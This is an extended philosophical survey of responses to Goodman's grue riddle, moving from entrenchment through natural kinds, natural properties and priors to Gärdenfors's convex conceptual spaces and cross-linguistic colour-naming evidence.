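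The rule faces the same difficulty when we apply it to itself. Dorst defines a hypothesis as "protoprojectible" if it is projectible and the time is before a certain date, or unprojectible and the time is after it. Every well-entrenched hypothesis that has so far proved projectible has also proved protoprojectible. To conclude that well-entrenched hypotheses will stay projectible, Goodman would have to prefer "projectible" because it is better entrenched, which assumes the rule in question. Dorst does not think this is a crippling problem, and it isn't one for a theory that only describes accepted practice, but it does show that past use cannot supply the guarantee wanted by someone troubled by luck.

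### Counterexamples to the rule

Other critics accepted Goodman's aim but argued that his rule sorted hypotheses wrongly. Howard Kahane, in *Nelson Goodman's Entrenchment Theory* (1965), offered counterexamples, some to the theory as a whole and some to parts it could not do without. Paul Teller followed with *Goodman's theory of projection* (1969). After the revision of 1970, Andrzej Zabludowski renewed the criticism in "Concerning a Fiction About How Facts Are Forecast" (1974). Joseph Ullian and Goodman replied in "Bad Company" (1975) and "Projectibility Unscathed" (1976), and Zabludowski was still answering in 1982. Dorst, who is unusually sympathetic to entrenchment, calls the attacks ingenious and the rebuttals equally brilliant.

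Donald Davidson had raised a different problem in "Emeroses by Other Names" (1966). An emerose, as before, is an emerald examined before *t* or a rose examined later. Let "gred" apply to things examined before *t* if they are green and to other things if they are red. If emeralds are green and roses are red, then all emeroses are gred. Davidson concluded that two predicates can each fail to form lawlike generalizations with ordinary predicates and still form one with each other, so no list of projectible predicates could settle which generalizations are lawlike.

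Goodman's rule compares whole hypotheses, so it can allow for some of this, but it allows for too much. Suppose that every rose examined so far has been red. "All emeroses are gred" is then supported (by green emeralds), unviolated and unexhausted. It conflicts with "all emeroses are green", which has the better entrenched predicate. But "all emeroses are green" implies that later roses are green, so it conflicts with the still better entrenched "all roses are red" and therefore cannot override anything. "All roses are red" also overrides every less entrenched hypothesis on which some later rose is not red. This removes the rivals of "all emeroses are gred", which is therefore projectible under the rule.

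This verdict is wrong if "projectible" means that examined instances give reason to expect further ones. The examined instances are all green emeralds, which give no reason to expect red roses. The red roses seen so far do give us a reason, but none of them is an emerose. Goodman could assign the hypothesis a very low degree of projectibility, since neither of its predicates has any record of past projection. But the basic test is still too lenient, because a hypothesis passes if it has no surviving rivals, whether or not its instances bear on its predictions.

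The test can also be too strict. Suppose every raven examined so far is black, every Arctic animal examined so far is white, and some unexamined ravens live in the Arctic. "All ravens are black" and "all Arctic animals are white" conflict over the color of those ravens. Both use familiar predicates with long records, so neither overrides the other, and the rule makes both nonprojectible. That result is reasonable for Arctic ravens, but the rule applies to the whole of each hypothesis, so it also withdraws support from the undisputed prediction that the next raven in Spain will be black. Moreover, the hypotheses conflict only if there are ravens in the Arctic, which the person applying the rule may not know.

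An overhypothesis would help, because animals of one species usually match in colour and animals of one region usually do not. Goodman could therefore repair this case, but only by letting overhypotheses decide conflicts that the three verdicts leave open. Counterexamples like these count against the claim that a comparison of records, applied to whole hypotheses, separates projectible hypotheses from unprojectible ones as careful reasoners do. They do not refute the idea that people prefer predicates with a record of past use. The claim about careful reasoners matters a great deal to Goodman, because he thought an accurate definition was all anyone could ask for.

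### Why past use and nothing deeper

Despite these difficulties, Goodman did not look for some feature of "green" that would explain its record. Dorst finds the reason in Goodman's 1960 reply to Barker and Achinstein. They had proposed that a single picture can represent all green things with one green pigment, whereas a picture of grue things needs green for those before *t* and blue for the rest. Goodman answered that a patch of black and white cross-hatching could stand for every grue thing. This is an unusual way to represent a colour, but anyone who excludes it for that reason is relying on what is customary in representation. In that case, Goodman thought, we may as well say directly that "green" is customary and "grue" is not.

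Dorst thinks Goodman would respond to any proposed criterion by reinterpreting its terms. For example, if someone suggests that green things are visibly similar and grue things are not, Goodman would find an unusual reading of "similar" on which grue things are similar and green things are not. The criterion then works only on the usual reading, which depends on past use. Even a bare list of the projectible predicates would depend on past use, because the words on the list would have to pick out the classes they have traditionally picked out.

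The argument proves less than Goodman needed. Every criterion is stated in words that get their meanings through use, but it does not follow that every criterion is *about* use. "Boils at 100 °C" also depends on what English speakers mean by "boils", and it still describes water. Dorst makes a similar complaint at the end of his thesis, where he argues that such reasoning would seem to show that any two objects share all their features.

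### Which class did past uses of "green" select?

If Goodman's argument does work, Dorst contends, it undermines entrenchment as well. Entrenchment belongs to classes, so before we can say that "green" is well entrenched, we need to know which class people were selecting when they used the word. Every stone anyone has called "green" so far has also been grue, so past use of the word fits the class of green things and the class of grue things equally well. If people were selecting grue things all along, the class of grue things is the well-entrenched one, and Goodman's rule favours predicting blue emeralds.

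Saul Kripke had raised a general version of this problem in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), his account of a paradox he found in Ludwig Wittgenstein. Suppose someone who has never added numbers as large as 57 is asked for 68 plus 57 and answers 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" he has always meant "quus", a function that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. If so, he should answer 5 to be faithful to what he used to mean. All his past sums fit both functions. He may say that he learned a rule, which was to count out two heaps of marbles, push them together and count the result. But he has counted only finitely many heaps, so the sceptic replies that by "count" he meant "quount", which agrees with counting except that it gives 5 for a heap made by joining two others if either had 57 or more marbles. The sceptic can reinterpret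 the words of any other rule he offers in the same way. Kripke noticed the connection with Goodman and remarked in a footnote that Goodman's discussion seems to presuppose that everyone knows which things "green" and "grue" apply to.

Dorst considers how one person might find out which class another selects with "green". Pointing at samples before *t* does not help, because every green sample is also grue. Describing the class takes more words, which raise the same question. On Dorst's reading, Goodman cannot appeal to a shared tendency to go on from the samples in the same way, because he held that the classes have no independent mark for such a tendency to respond to. A speaker cannot appeal to her own past use either, because if only use distinguishes the two classes, nothing about her past makes it true that she was using one rather than the other.

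Goodman might have refused to address the question. He opens *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* by observing that any explanation has to take something as clear, and he could have included the classes that ordinary words select. Dorst replies that these would be an odd thing to take as clear. If Goodman's arguments make it doubtful which classes we should use to predict the behaviour of emeralds, they make it equally doubtful which classes other people have been using, because both inferences extend a finite record to new cases.

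The better defence is to give up the claim that only use separates green from grue. An emerald dug up after *t* belongs to one class or the other whatever anyone calls it, and English speakers who see a green one will call it "green" without asking when it came out of the ground. They already have this tendency, and it seems enough to settle which class they have been selecting. Kripke's sceptic would object that it shows how people will use the word, not how they ought to. But Goodman's theory only requires settling which class the record belongs to. In *Problems and Projects* he allowed that a psychological explanation of people's choice of predicates would not conflict with his account, although he thought one would be very hard to find.

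This defence makes entrenchment depend on how human beings sort things, and past use favours green only for that reason. People with different tendencies could have made exactly the same utterances before *t* and entrenched a different class.

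## The view that natural properties and kinds decide

English speakers group green emeralds together regardless of when they were examined, perhaps because green emeralds really are alike in a way that grue ones are not. If so, "green" is projectible because of a fact about the stones, whatever words people have used. Any account of this sort has to say what the likeness consists in and why someone who has seen only emeralds examined before *t* should rely on it.

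### Quine on kinds and similarity

In "Natural Kinds", Quine (1969) held that a projectible predicate is one that is true of all and only the things of some kind. Ravens form a kind, and so do black things and green things, but grue things do not. He began with a puzzle of Hempel's. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf is neither black nor a raven, so it is an instance of the second sentence. If instances always confirm a generalization, the leaf also confirms that all ravens are black, although looking at leaves seems to be no way to study ravens.

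Quine answered Hempel's puzzle by arguing that the complement of a projectible predicate, which applies to everything the predicate does not, need not be projectible. A black raven supports "all ravens are black", and so indirectly supports the equivalent "all non-black things are non-ravens". A green leaf supports neither, because neither the non-black things nor the non-ravens form a kind. On this view, Hempel's puzzle and Goodman's both arise from unprojectible predicates. Quine's answer also weakens the hope of building every projectible predicate from ones that a teacher can define by pointing, since adding "not" can make a projectible predicate unprojectible.

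Things form a kind by being similar to one another. A green emerald resembles another green emerald more closely than it resembles a blue one, even if the blue one is grue and so is the first. Quine could not define similarity in logical terms, and later writers turned to geometrical models of it. Dorst attributes to Goodman the complaint that "similar" means only what custom has made it mean. Quine's reply is that animals have standards of similarity without having words. An animal rewarded for responding to a red circle will respond to a pink ellipse more readily than to a blue triangle. A creature with no such standard could never form a habit, because every new stimulus would be equally similar to the old ones. So some standard must be inborn, and it would explain why children who see green samples learn "green" and not "grue".

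An inborn standard of similarity explains what people expect, but not why their expectations so often come true. Quine's answer, in a passage reproduced in Evolving Thoughts' *Evolution Quotes* (2012), was that this sense of similarity is "presumably an evolutionary product of natural selection", to the extent that it gives people reasonable success in their simplest inductions. Creatures whose standards misled them about food and predators tended to die before they could reproduce.

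### What natural selection can and cannot explain

Goodman's objection to evolutionary explanations applies here too. Natural selection acts only on differences that have already affected survival, and animals that project "green" and animals that project "grue" behave alike until *t*.

Natural selection offers a good explanation of why no known animal projects "grue", but the energy a nervous system uses has no bearing on the colour of buried emeralds. A biologist might argue that animals that project "grue" would need extra machinery. They would have to keep track of the date and of which things had been examined, and their nervous systems would have to change their expectations at *t*. This machinery would use energy and bring no benefit before *t*, so selection would tend to remove it. But if the remaining emeralds were blue, the animals without it would be wrong about them.

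Something similar has happened with human expectations about speed. If two trains approach a station from opposite sides at 100 kilometres an hour each, it seems obvious that a passenger on one will measure the other approaching at 200. Special relativity gives a slightly lower figure, but the difference is too small to notice. If two spaceships do the same at half the speed of light each, the theory gives four fifths of the speed of light, while simple addition gives the full speed of light. Either rule would have worked equally well for our ancestors, and the one that people find obvious fails outside the range in which it was tested.

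Quine thought philosophy had no standpoint outside science, so he saw nothing wrong in using biology to explain why inductions succeed. He did not claim to justify induction from scratch. His approach is fair as an explanation of past success, but it gives us no way to choose between two rules with the same past success, because the biology itself rests on generalizations that have grue-like rivals. Bradley (2020) similarly argues in *Naturalness as a Constraint on Priors* that the past success of simple theories supports trusting them in future only for someone who already has reason to expect that success to continue.

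Quine also thought that science improves on our inborn standard of similarity. Colour dominates human perception but matters little in physics, and whales look like fish but are mammals. Chemists can compare substances by their molecules, without a general notion of similarity. It is therefore unclear how far Quine's kinds belong to the world and how far they depend on the creatures that sort it. Hubálek (2025) begins a discussion of Quine's naturalism with a note describing natural selection as "the great solvent", which dissolves realism and idealism into each other.

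### Lewis's natural properties

David Lewis gave a firmly realist answer in *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983). He counted any class of things as a property, however miscellaneous the class. Any two things then share infinitely many properties and differ in infinitely many others, even if they are perfect duplicates or have nothing noticeable in common. So sharing a property does not by itself make two things alike. Lewis therefore singled out a small minority of properties as natural. Sharing these makes things resemble each other, and they are relevant to what things can cause. The usual candidates for perfectly natural properties come from fundamental physics, such as mass and electric charge.

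Lewis took much of this from the Australian philosopher David Armstrong, who believed in universals, entities wholly present in each thing that has them. But Lewis thought a philosopher could do without universals and accept the difference between natural and unnatural properties as a basic fact. He stated that being grue does not make all grue things resemble one another, and on his view this is true whatever anyone's language or customs are.

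Naturalness may also determine which class of things people have meant by "green". Past uses of the word fit the green things and the grue things equally well, but green is more natural, so a sensible interpreter should take people to have meant green. Lewis also relied on a principle of charity, by which an interpreter credits people with beliefs that are reasonable given their experience. As Bradley points out, this assumes that expecting green emeralds is more reasonable than expecting grue ones, and Lewis never argued for this.

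Green is not a perfectly natural property. Lewis thought it unlikely that any universal corresponds to a colour, so he needed degrees of naturalness. In 1983 he suggested that a property like being metallic could be natural to some degree because a close-knit family of universals lies behind it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Natural Properties* attributes a more definite ranking to his book *On the Plurality of Worlds* (1986), in which a property is less natural the longer and more complicated its definition in perfectly natural terms is.

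To see how this separates green from grue, let *G* be the shortest definition of "green" in those terms, *B* the shortest definition of "blue", and *E* the shortest definition of "examined before *t*". "Grue" then means "*E* and *G*, or not-*E* and *B*", which contains *G* and *B* once each and *E* twice. A grue-speaker may still define "green" from "grue" and "bleen", but he must spell out those words too, so his definition contains *G* and *B* twice each and *E* six times. The symmetry between the two vocabularies disappears because both speakers have to start from the same basic list. *E* is also extremely long, since it must define examination in terms of particles and fields. Nobody has written out any of these definitions, so "grue" could have a shorter one, but it is hard to imagine what it would be.

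The ranking also places the predicate that applies to green things of up to two kilograms and to heavier blue things below "green", because its definition needs *G*, *B* and a threshold of mass. A ban on naming places and times does not exclude this predicate. Because the ranking is a matter of degree, it still allows us to say that water is liquid below one temperature and steam above another.

Still, ranking properties by the length of their definitions is an uncertain method. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Natural Properties*, the ranking may depend heavily on which ways of building complex predicates we allow. Theodore Sider is optimistic that the properties we care about have finite definitions, but he too thinks that ranking them will take more than length. If the definitions of "green" and "grue" were both infinite, counting symbols could not rank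 one above the other.

Colours raise a further doubt, because surfaces that reflect light in physically different ways can look the same green. The things we call green may therefore be nearly as mixed as the two minerals called jade. *On Gomez Sanchez on naturalness and laws* describes one option, that such properties are natural only because humans find them easy to work with. Intelligent fish with other senses might find our colour generalizations as contrived as we find grue. Anyone who takes this option gives up the claim that green's advantage over grue is independent of us.

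### Kinds that causes hold together

American cents minted since 1983 have no short definition in physics either, yet examining a few hundred of them gives good reason to expect the next to be mostly zinc. A better explanation is that one manufacturing process makes them all. The philosopher Richard Boyd based a general account of kinds on such causes. In his account, kinds are homeostatic property clusters, families of properties that tend to occur together because underlying mechanisms keep them together. No single property is necessary, so a tiger born without stripes is still a tiger. Interbreeding, inheritance and a shared pattern of development explain why most tigers have stripes along with the same teeth, gait and diet.

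Boyd (1991), in *Enthusiasm for Natural Kinds*, argued that we should treat any such cluster, and any social kind, like a natural kind if referring to it is important for explanation or induction. This allows much more than Lewis's list of basic properties does. But P. D. Magnus objects that it leaves out electrons, which are a natural kind although no mechanism holds a cluster of properties together in them.

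Hilary Kornblith used the account to explain why induction works in *Inductive Inference and Its Natural Ground* (1993). If a mechanism makes samples of copper alike in melting point, density and the way they conduct electricity, someone who recognizes a piece of metal as copper by some of these properties can infer the others. If the mechanism makes all copper conduct, testing one sample gives as much support for that generalization as testing a thousand. No mechanism gives the men in a room the same birth order, so observing that one is a third son gives us no evidence about the others.

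On this account, emeralds and green things also play different parts in the induction. *Natural Kinds and Natural Kind Terms* (2008) recalls John Stuart Mill's contrast between white things, which have little in common except being white, and kinds whose members share so many properties that nobody ever finishes discovering them. Green things are like white things in this respect, but emeralds are a kind of the second sort, and their colour is one of the properties they share. An emerald is a crystal of beryl with traces of chromium or vanadium, which absorb much of the red and violet light and let the green through. Beryl with traces of iron can be blue, and jewellers call it aquamarine. For the grue hypothesis to be true, the composition of stones that formed millions of years ago would have to match the dates on which people later examined them.

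This is what makes the hypothesis incredible, and Boyd and Kornblith can explain why more fully than Norton, who cited only a fact about gems. But a mechanism helps with unexamined cases only if it is present in them, and every test of the chemistry of emeralds also tested a rival chemistry that differs for stones first examined after *t*. If knowledge requires only a reliable method, Kornblith can reply that people whose sense of kinds follows the causes will make reliable inductions, whether or not they can prove it. That reply does not help someone who, like Roberts, wants a reason to choose one pattern over another before seeing the results.

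The view also risks circularity. Muhammad Ali Khalidi describes how scientists revise their categories until the members of each share important properties, including projectible ones. If projectibility is part of what makes a kind natural, we cannot explain projectibility by saying that the kind is natural. Boyd can avoid this circularity by basing the explanation on the mechanisms. Goodman would not have sought a general explanation. Hacking (2007) reports in *Natural Kinds* that, on Goodman's view, we can say that some kinds are relevant for a particular purpose, but nothing more general.

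### Why should a reasoner favour what is natural?

Even if Lewis is right that green is objectively more natural than grue, it does not follow that we should expect emeralds to be green, or that we can tell which properties are natural. Dorr and Hawthorne, in *Naturalness*, note that some philosophers have enthusiastically adopted Lewis's talk of naturalness, while others think it has made metaphysics much worse. They examine separately the roles that philosophers have given to naturalness, which raises the question of whether one ranking of properties can fill them all. Colours give us reason to doubt it, because sharing a colour makes things look alike, yet colours have little place in fundamental physics. Guiding induction is a further role, and a property's suitability for the others does not show that it is suitable for this one.

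Bradley defends the view that naturalness determines which predicates are projectible, and states it in terms of priors, the probabilities a reasoner assigns before considering the evidence. For example, two emeralds, *a* and *b*, might each be green or blue, with *b* examined before *t* and *a* afterwards. A reasoner who learns that *b* is green rules out the possibilities in which it is blue and rescales the probabilities of the rest to add up to 1. The table gives three sets of priors and their results.

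| Colours of the two emeralds | Equal priors | Favouring uniformity in green and blue | Favouring uniformity in grue and bleen |
|---|---|---|---|
| *b* green, *a* green | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| *b* green, *a* blue | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| *b* blue, *a* green | 1/4 | 1/6 | 1/3 |
| *b* blue, *a* blue | 1/4 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| Chance that *a* is green, given that *b* is green | 1/2 | 2/3 | 1/3 |

A reasoner with equal priors learns nothing about *a* from *b*. The second set of priors gives ordinary induction, and the third gives its opposite. Bradley selects the second set by adapting Lewis's method for comparing scientific theories. Lewis noted that anyone can make a theory look as simple as possible by inventing a predicate *F* for the things in worlds where the theory is true, and then writing the theory as "everything is *F*". To prevent this, he proposed writing every theory using only predicates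 for perfectly natural properties. Bradley suggests doing the same with hypotheses and giving higher priors to those with simpler descriptions. "All emeralds are grue if examined before *t* and bleen otherwise" can then be shortened to "all emeralds are green", if we pretend for the example that colours are perfectly natural.

He also considers deriving the priors from laws of nature, an approach he takes from Michael Huemer. Suppose a law gives every emerald a 100%, 50% or 0% chance of being green, and we consider the three possible laws equally probable. Under the middle law the two emeralds can still match by chance, so the priors, in the order of the table, are 5/12, 1/12, 1/12 and 5/12. Learning that *b* is green then raises the probability that *a* is green to 5/6. But this approach still depends partly on naturalness, because without it we would have to count laws that give emeralds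 a chance of being grue.

Bradley says it is rational to favour natural properties because doing so is part of what rationality is, just as being H₂O is part of what water is. He supports this with the case of jade. Samples of jade look and feel alike, yet no one in the debate over whether "jade" is projectible has argued that it is projectible for that reason. He concludes that we project underlying properties rather than appearances. The example is too weak to support his claim, because everyone in that debate already knew that jade is two minerals. Before chemists separated them in the nineteenth century, a careful buyer would have reasoned from one piece of jade to the next. Our reluctance to do so now reflects what we have learned, whereas a prior is supposed to come before any learning.

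Carrie Jenkins objects that, on such a view, some feature of a proposition seems to attract justification by magic. Bradley replies that the same question arises for every criterion, including simplicity. That is true, but it only shows that his rivals have the same problem. Brian Hedden, who would favour good explanations instead, asks how naturalness could help someone who sees dark clouds and expects rain, since rain is no more natural than its absence. Bradley has a better answer to this objection, which is that naturalness fixes only the priors, and the memory of rain after earlier dark clouds then supports the expectation.

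The harder problem is recognizing natural properties. One of the roles that Dorr and Hawthorne discuss, which they call "Empiricism", implies that we find out which properties are perfectly natural mainly by investigation. But investigation relies on induction, so its results cannot guide our first inductions. Michael Titelbaum has argued that agents cannot discover natural properties empirically. Bradley accepts this and claims that they can discover them a priori. He thinks that a rational agent given a physics textbook for each possible world could tell which of the properties described were fundamental without knowing which book described the actual world. He leaves open how the agent would do this and how to set priors between worlds with different fundamental properties, such as a Newtonian world and a quantum one. It is also unclear how this ideal agent is relevant to jewellers, who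 had good reason to expect green emeralds long before quantum theory existed.

Avni (2024), in *Indistinguishability as a constraint on priors*, argues that a reasoner can get the same results without natural properties. The method records the first experience as 0. Each later experience gets the same number as any earlier one that the agent cannot tell apart from it, or a new number if there is none. Twenty green emeralds followed by more green ones produce only 0s, while twenty green ones followed by blue ones produce 0s and then 1s. The first pattern gets the higher prior because it is simpler, and the method does not use the words "green" or "grue" to assign it.

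Avni's and Bradley's methods both need a measure of simplicity, but Avni's does not require anyone to identify the fundamental properties of the world. Avni's method does have an odd consequence for human beings. Perhaps no one ever has two experiences that are exactly alike. If so, the record of a person's experiences runs 0, 1, 2 and so on, and its simplest continuation is that no experience will ever repeat. Avni sets this aside on the ground that both methods describe ideal agents, not people.

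Avni raises a deeper difficulty with the case of a Venusian who sees colours as we do but also hears a beep whenever she meets something grue. After she has seen twenty green emeralds, each with a beep, by the method she should expect more of the same. Avni considers that reasonable even if it turns out to be false. But suppose the Venusian learns before *t* that beeps accompany all and only grue things. She then knows that emeralds first examined after *t* will be either green and silent or blue and beeping. Either experience would be new to her, and either would produce 0s followed by 1s. The method therefore gives her no reason to prefer one to the other, although the emeralds she has seen are as green as ours.

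## The view that projectible predicates are convex regions of a similarity space

Quine thought that people project "green" because green things strike them as similar, but he could not define similarity in logical terms. The philosopher and cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors defined it geometrically, as closeness in a space, and held that a projectible predicate must pick out a convex region of that space.

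Gärdenfors (1990), in *Induction, Conceptual Spaces and AI*, traced the riddle to theories of induction that start from a given language. Logic treats all the basic predicates of a language alike, so it gives no reason to prefer "green" to "grue". He therefore looked at how people represent what they observe before they put it into words. He developed this approach further in *Conceptual Spaces* (2000).

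### Qualities as dimensions

A conceptual space, in Gärdenfors's sense, consists of quality dimensions such as weight, temperature, pitch and time. Each has its own structure. Time is a line, hue is a circle, and weight is a half-line that starts at zero. Gärdenfors notes that these structures can be revised, since some chemists once considered negative weights to defend the theory of phlogiston, a substance supposed to escape from burning things.

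Observing an object gives it a location in the space. Dimensions that always occur together form a single domain. Hue, brightness and saturation form the domain of colour, because nothing can have a hue without also having some brightness and saturation. A property such as green is a region of one domain. A concept such as apple combines regions from several domains, including colour, shape and taste, with information about how they go together.

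A region is convex if it contains every point that lies between any two of its points. A disc is convex, but a ring is not, because a line across the hole joins two points of the ring but passes outside it. In *Three Levels of Inductive Inference*, Gärdenfors (1992) proposed the rule that only properties corresponding to convex regions may be used in induction. He offered convexity as a necessary condition, though perhaps not a sufficient one.

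The rule excludes some of the predicates that Quine wanted kinds to exclude. "Not green" fails the test, because yellow and blue are both outside green but green lies between them on the hue circle. "Not black" may pass, however, because black is at one tip of the space of colours, and slicing the tip off a convex solid leaves a convex solid. Quine's answer to Hempel's puzzle about ravens requires "non-black" to be unprojectible, so convexity of colours alone cannot give that answer.

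### Green and grue in a plane of hue and time

To apply the test to "grue", we need a space with at least two dimensions, hue and time. If we number hues in degrees around the colour circle, green runs from 120 to 170, turquoise from 170 to 190 and blue from 190 to 250. Green fills a horizontal band across the plane, while grue fills the green band up to *t* and the blue band afterwards. The table gives the midpoints of pairs of points, with times in years.

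| First point | Second point | Midpoint | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green: hue 150, *t* − 10 | Green: hue 130, *t* + 10 | Hue 140, *t* | Green |
| Grue: hue 150, *t* − 10 | Grue: hue 210, *t* + 10 | Hue 180, *t* | Turquoise, so neither grue nor bleen |
| Grue: hue 160, *t* − 10 | Grue: hue 240, *t* + 2 | Hue 200, *t* − 4 | Blue before *t*, so bleen |

Any point between two green points is also green, so green is convex. The second row shows that grue is not. The third row shows the same thing with a midpoint that is plainly blue, so the result holds even if turquoise is just a borderline case and green and blue really meet.

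These results do not depend on how many years of difference we count as equal to one degree of hue, because a midpoint stays a midpoint when an axis is stretched or shrunk. But bending the space can change them. On a flat colour disc with grey at the centre, a straight line between two equally vivid greens passes through duller ones, and it may enter grey if the two are far enough apart. If we instead use hue (the angle) and vividness (the distance from the centre) as the dimensions, every colour between the two greens is just as vivid as they are. So whether a region is convex depends on which dimensions we use and on what counts as "between".

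The diagram also simplifies Goodman's definition. Gärdenfors calls a thing grue if it is green before *t* and blue afterwards, whereas Goodman's definition depends on when someone examined the thing. Scorzato (2025), in *A not-too-simple solution to Goodman's New Riddle of induction*, agrees with Gärdenfors that the difference does not affect the main argument, because the time axis can stand for the date when someone first saw each stone. The diagram would still need a place for stones that nobody ever sees, which have no such date but are grue if they are blue.

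### From a few samples to a region

Convex regions are easy to learn from examples. Suppose a child has seen greens at hues 140 and 150 and blues at 215 and 225. If she remembers only the average of each group, 145 and 220, and gives every new hue the name of the nearer average, her border falls at 182.5. Four samples are then enough for her to classify every hue between the two averages. Psychologists call a typical case, like each of these averages, a prototype. In more dimensions, the border between two prototypes is a flat surface halfway between them, and each region is what remains after cutting along these surfaces. The regions are always convex if distance is measured in the ordinary way.

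Prototypes also fit the psychologist Eleanor Rosch's finding that people judge some members of a category to be better examples than others. For instance, they consider an orange a more typical fruit than a durian. A definition that sorts things only into members and non-members does not explain this, but a region can, because more typical members lie nearer its centre and less typical ones nearer its edge.

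People may not measure distance to prototypes in this simple way. Hernández-Conde, in *A case against convexity in conceptual spaces*, argues that requiring convexity causes trouble even within Gärdenfors's own theory. One of his objections is that a category based on more examples might extend further. Suppose one prototype is at 0, based on three examples, and another is at 10, based on one, and each distance is divided by the number of examples. The second category then covers everything from 7.5 to 15, and the first covers both sides of it, so the first is not convex. Gärdenfors replied that which rule people follow is an empirical question, and that he knew of no psychological data in favour of the alternative. The reply is fair, but it makes convexity a hypothesis about human categories rather than a consequence of the idea of a similarity space.

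### A space built on grue and bleen

The obvious objection is that someone could choose other dimensions. In *Conceptual Space and Projectibility*, Täljedal draws a colour circle for a grue-speaker whose "grue" switches in 2000. The circle has grue where ours has green, bleen where ours has blue, and "yellet", which is yellow before 2000 and violet afterwards, where ours has yellow. Grue always lies between bleen and yellet, just as green lies between blue and yellow. If we add time to this circle as a second dimension, grue fills an unbroken band and is convex, while green jumps from one band to another in 2000, so Goodman's symmetry between green and grue reappears.

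Gärdenfors conceded in 1990 that it is easy to construct a space in which "grue" is convex, but he replied that such a space is not legitimate because its dimensions are not natural. Täljedal concludes that the choice of dimensions, rather than convexity, excludes "grue", since that choice determines whether the predicate is convex.

Täljedal's circle is hard to dismiss by asking people which colours look alike. After 2000, it is a mirror image of ours, with blue swapped with green, yellow with violet, and red with orange. If the circle is perfectly regular, mirroring it does not change the distance between any two colours seen at the same time. The two spaces differ only in how they relate a colour seen before the switch to one seen after it, and nobody can compare two such colours before the switch.

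Gärdenfors replies that we do not choose our dimensions freely. Some are probably inborn, such as colour, pitch and ordinary space. Children learn others, such as volume, which five-year-olds in Jean Piaget's experiments did not distinguish from the height of the liquid in a glass. Science introduces others, as when Newton separated mass from weight.

This view explains well why people project "green", because human eyes and brains determine which similarity space people use, and a grue-speaker cannot change that by drawing a different diagram. It gives a weaker answer to whether emeralds first examined after *t* will be green. If the dimensions are inborn, the answer again relies on Quine's appeal to natural selection and has the same limits. If science introduced them, the observations that led scientists to accept them also fit theories built on other dimensions. Gärdenfors recognized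 that choosing between spaces is a further problem of induction.

Scorzato appeals to measurement instead of perception. He argues that the margin of error around any direct measurement must form a convex region. Nobody reports a single thermometer reading as "either 20 ± 1 °C or 30 ± 1 °C". Suppose someone first sees a green emerald at almost exactly *t*, with a clock that may be five minutes fast or slow. Her readings form a single box, covering a narrow range of hues and ten minutes of time. In a grue-speaker's terms, the same readings form two separate boxes, because the stone is either grue and first seen before *t*, or bleen and first seen after it. A single box around both would also allow for a blue stone, which her colour reading has ruled out, and a box around only one would imply more precision than her clock has.

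Scorzato concludes that people can measure grue with a colorimeter and a clock, but not directly. He allows that someone might propose a device that measures it directly with the same accuracy, but thinks it would need new laws of electrodynamics and a new observable quantity. The argument identifies a real difference between green and grue, since redefining words does not produce an instrument. However, our confidence that no such laws will matter after *t* comes from physics tested before *t*. This would not trouble Scorzato, because he wants to describe how scientists choose between theories and says he does not try to show that their choices must be right.

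### Mortal, fragile and other predicates that change

The convexity test also excludes predicates that switch from one color to another at a certain weight, which a ban on predicates that mention dates does not. For example, a predicate that applies to green things weighing up to two kilograms and to blue things weighing more covers two bands in a plane of hue and weight. Together the bands are not convex, so the predicate fails for the same reason as "grue".

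Täljedal objects that the test excludes too much. All human beings are mortal, and "mortal" is as projectible as any predicate. But if we plot a person's state against time, a mortal person is alive up to some point and dead afterwards, which is the same broken shape as "grue". "Fragile" has that shape when we plot a glass's state against the force of an impact, since the glass is whole after a light tap and broken after a heavy blow. A predicate for the way water changes from ice to liquid to steam as its temperature rises has it too.

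Gärdenfors could answer that these are the wrong diagrams. Fragility can be represented on a single dimension, the force needed to break a thing, and fragile things then occupy a convex region at the low end. Mortality can be represented as a finite length of life. But anyone who redraws the diagram for "fragile" must explain why a grue-speaker may not redraw it for "grue". The best explanation is that materials really have a breaking strength, which depends on their structure and which engineers can measure in several independent ways. This is an empirical claim about materials that can't be derived from the shape of a region.

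Täljedal suggests that "grue" might be projectible too, and that the green emeralds examined so far fail to confirm the grue hypothesis only because nobody has yet seen a stone in both of its states. This explanation works for stones that change colour. But on Goodman's definition, an emerald examined before *t* needs only to be green to be grue, so the green emeralds already examined are complete instances.

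The philosopher Thomas Mormann kept the geometry but argued in 1993 that convexity is a flawed test for "grue" and that connectedness (being all in one piece) and closedness (including its own boundary) serve better. Scorzato disagrees about connectedness because the two parts of the split box can touch. This happens when a colour reading is so imprecise that its range for green overlaps its range for blue, and the resulting region is connected but still not convex.

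### Colour words across languages

Researchers can test whether people's categories are convex, and colour words have provided the best data. In the late 1970s, fieldworkers for the World Color Survey showed 330 colour chips to speakers of 110 unwritten languages, usually about 25 per language, and asked them to name each chip.

The linguist Gerhard Jäger used these answers in *Natural Color Categories Are Convex Sets* (2010). He placed the chips in CIELAB, a standard colour space in which distances roughly match how different two colours look. Because individual answers vary widely, he first used a statistical method to keep the main patterns and remove the rest. He then looked for flat boundaries that would separate each colour category from every other with as few chips as possible on the wrong side. Such boundaries produce convex regions, so the share of chips on the right side measures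 how close the categories are to being convex. That share averaged more than 90%. This strongly supports the claim that colour words name roughly convex regions, though removing the irregularities first must have raised the share, and the result is weaker evidence about any one speaker's use of the words.

In *Color naming reflects optimal partitions of color space* (2007), Terry Regier, Paul Kay and Naveen Khetarpal scored ways of dividing up the colour chips by how similar the colours were within a category and how different they were across categories. A computer search for the highest-scoring divisions into three, four, five and six categories produced maps that resembled those of some real languages. They also shifted each language's map of colour words around the hue circle by various amounts. For about three quarters of the languages, the real map scored higher than every shifted version,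 so the boundaries of colour words are not just arbitrary conventions. The score does not measure convexity, but grouping similar colours together tends to produce compact regions.

Vowels show a similar pattern. Gärdenfors cites a 1961 study by Grant Fairbanks and Patti Grubb of American speakers, in which the best examples of each vowel formed a convex region in a plane whose axes were two frequencies in the sound. This helps answer the complaint that a theorist can pick dimensions to suit the categories, because people had the vowels long before phoneticians discovered that these two frequencies distinguish them.

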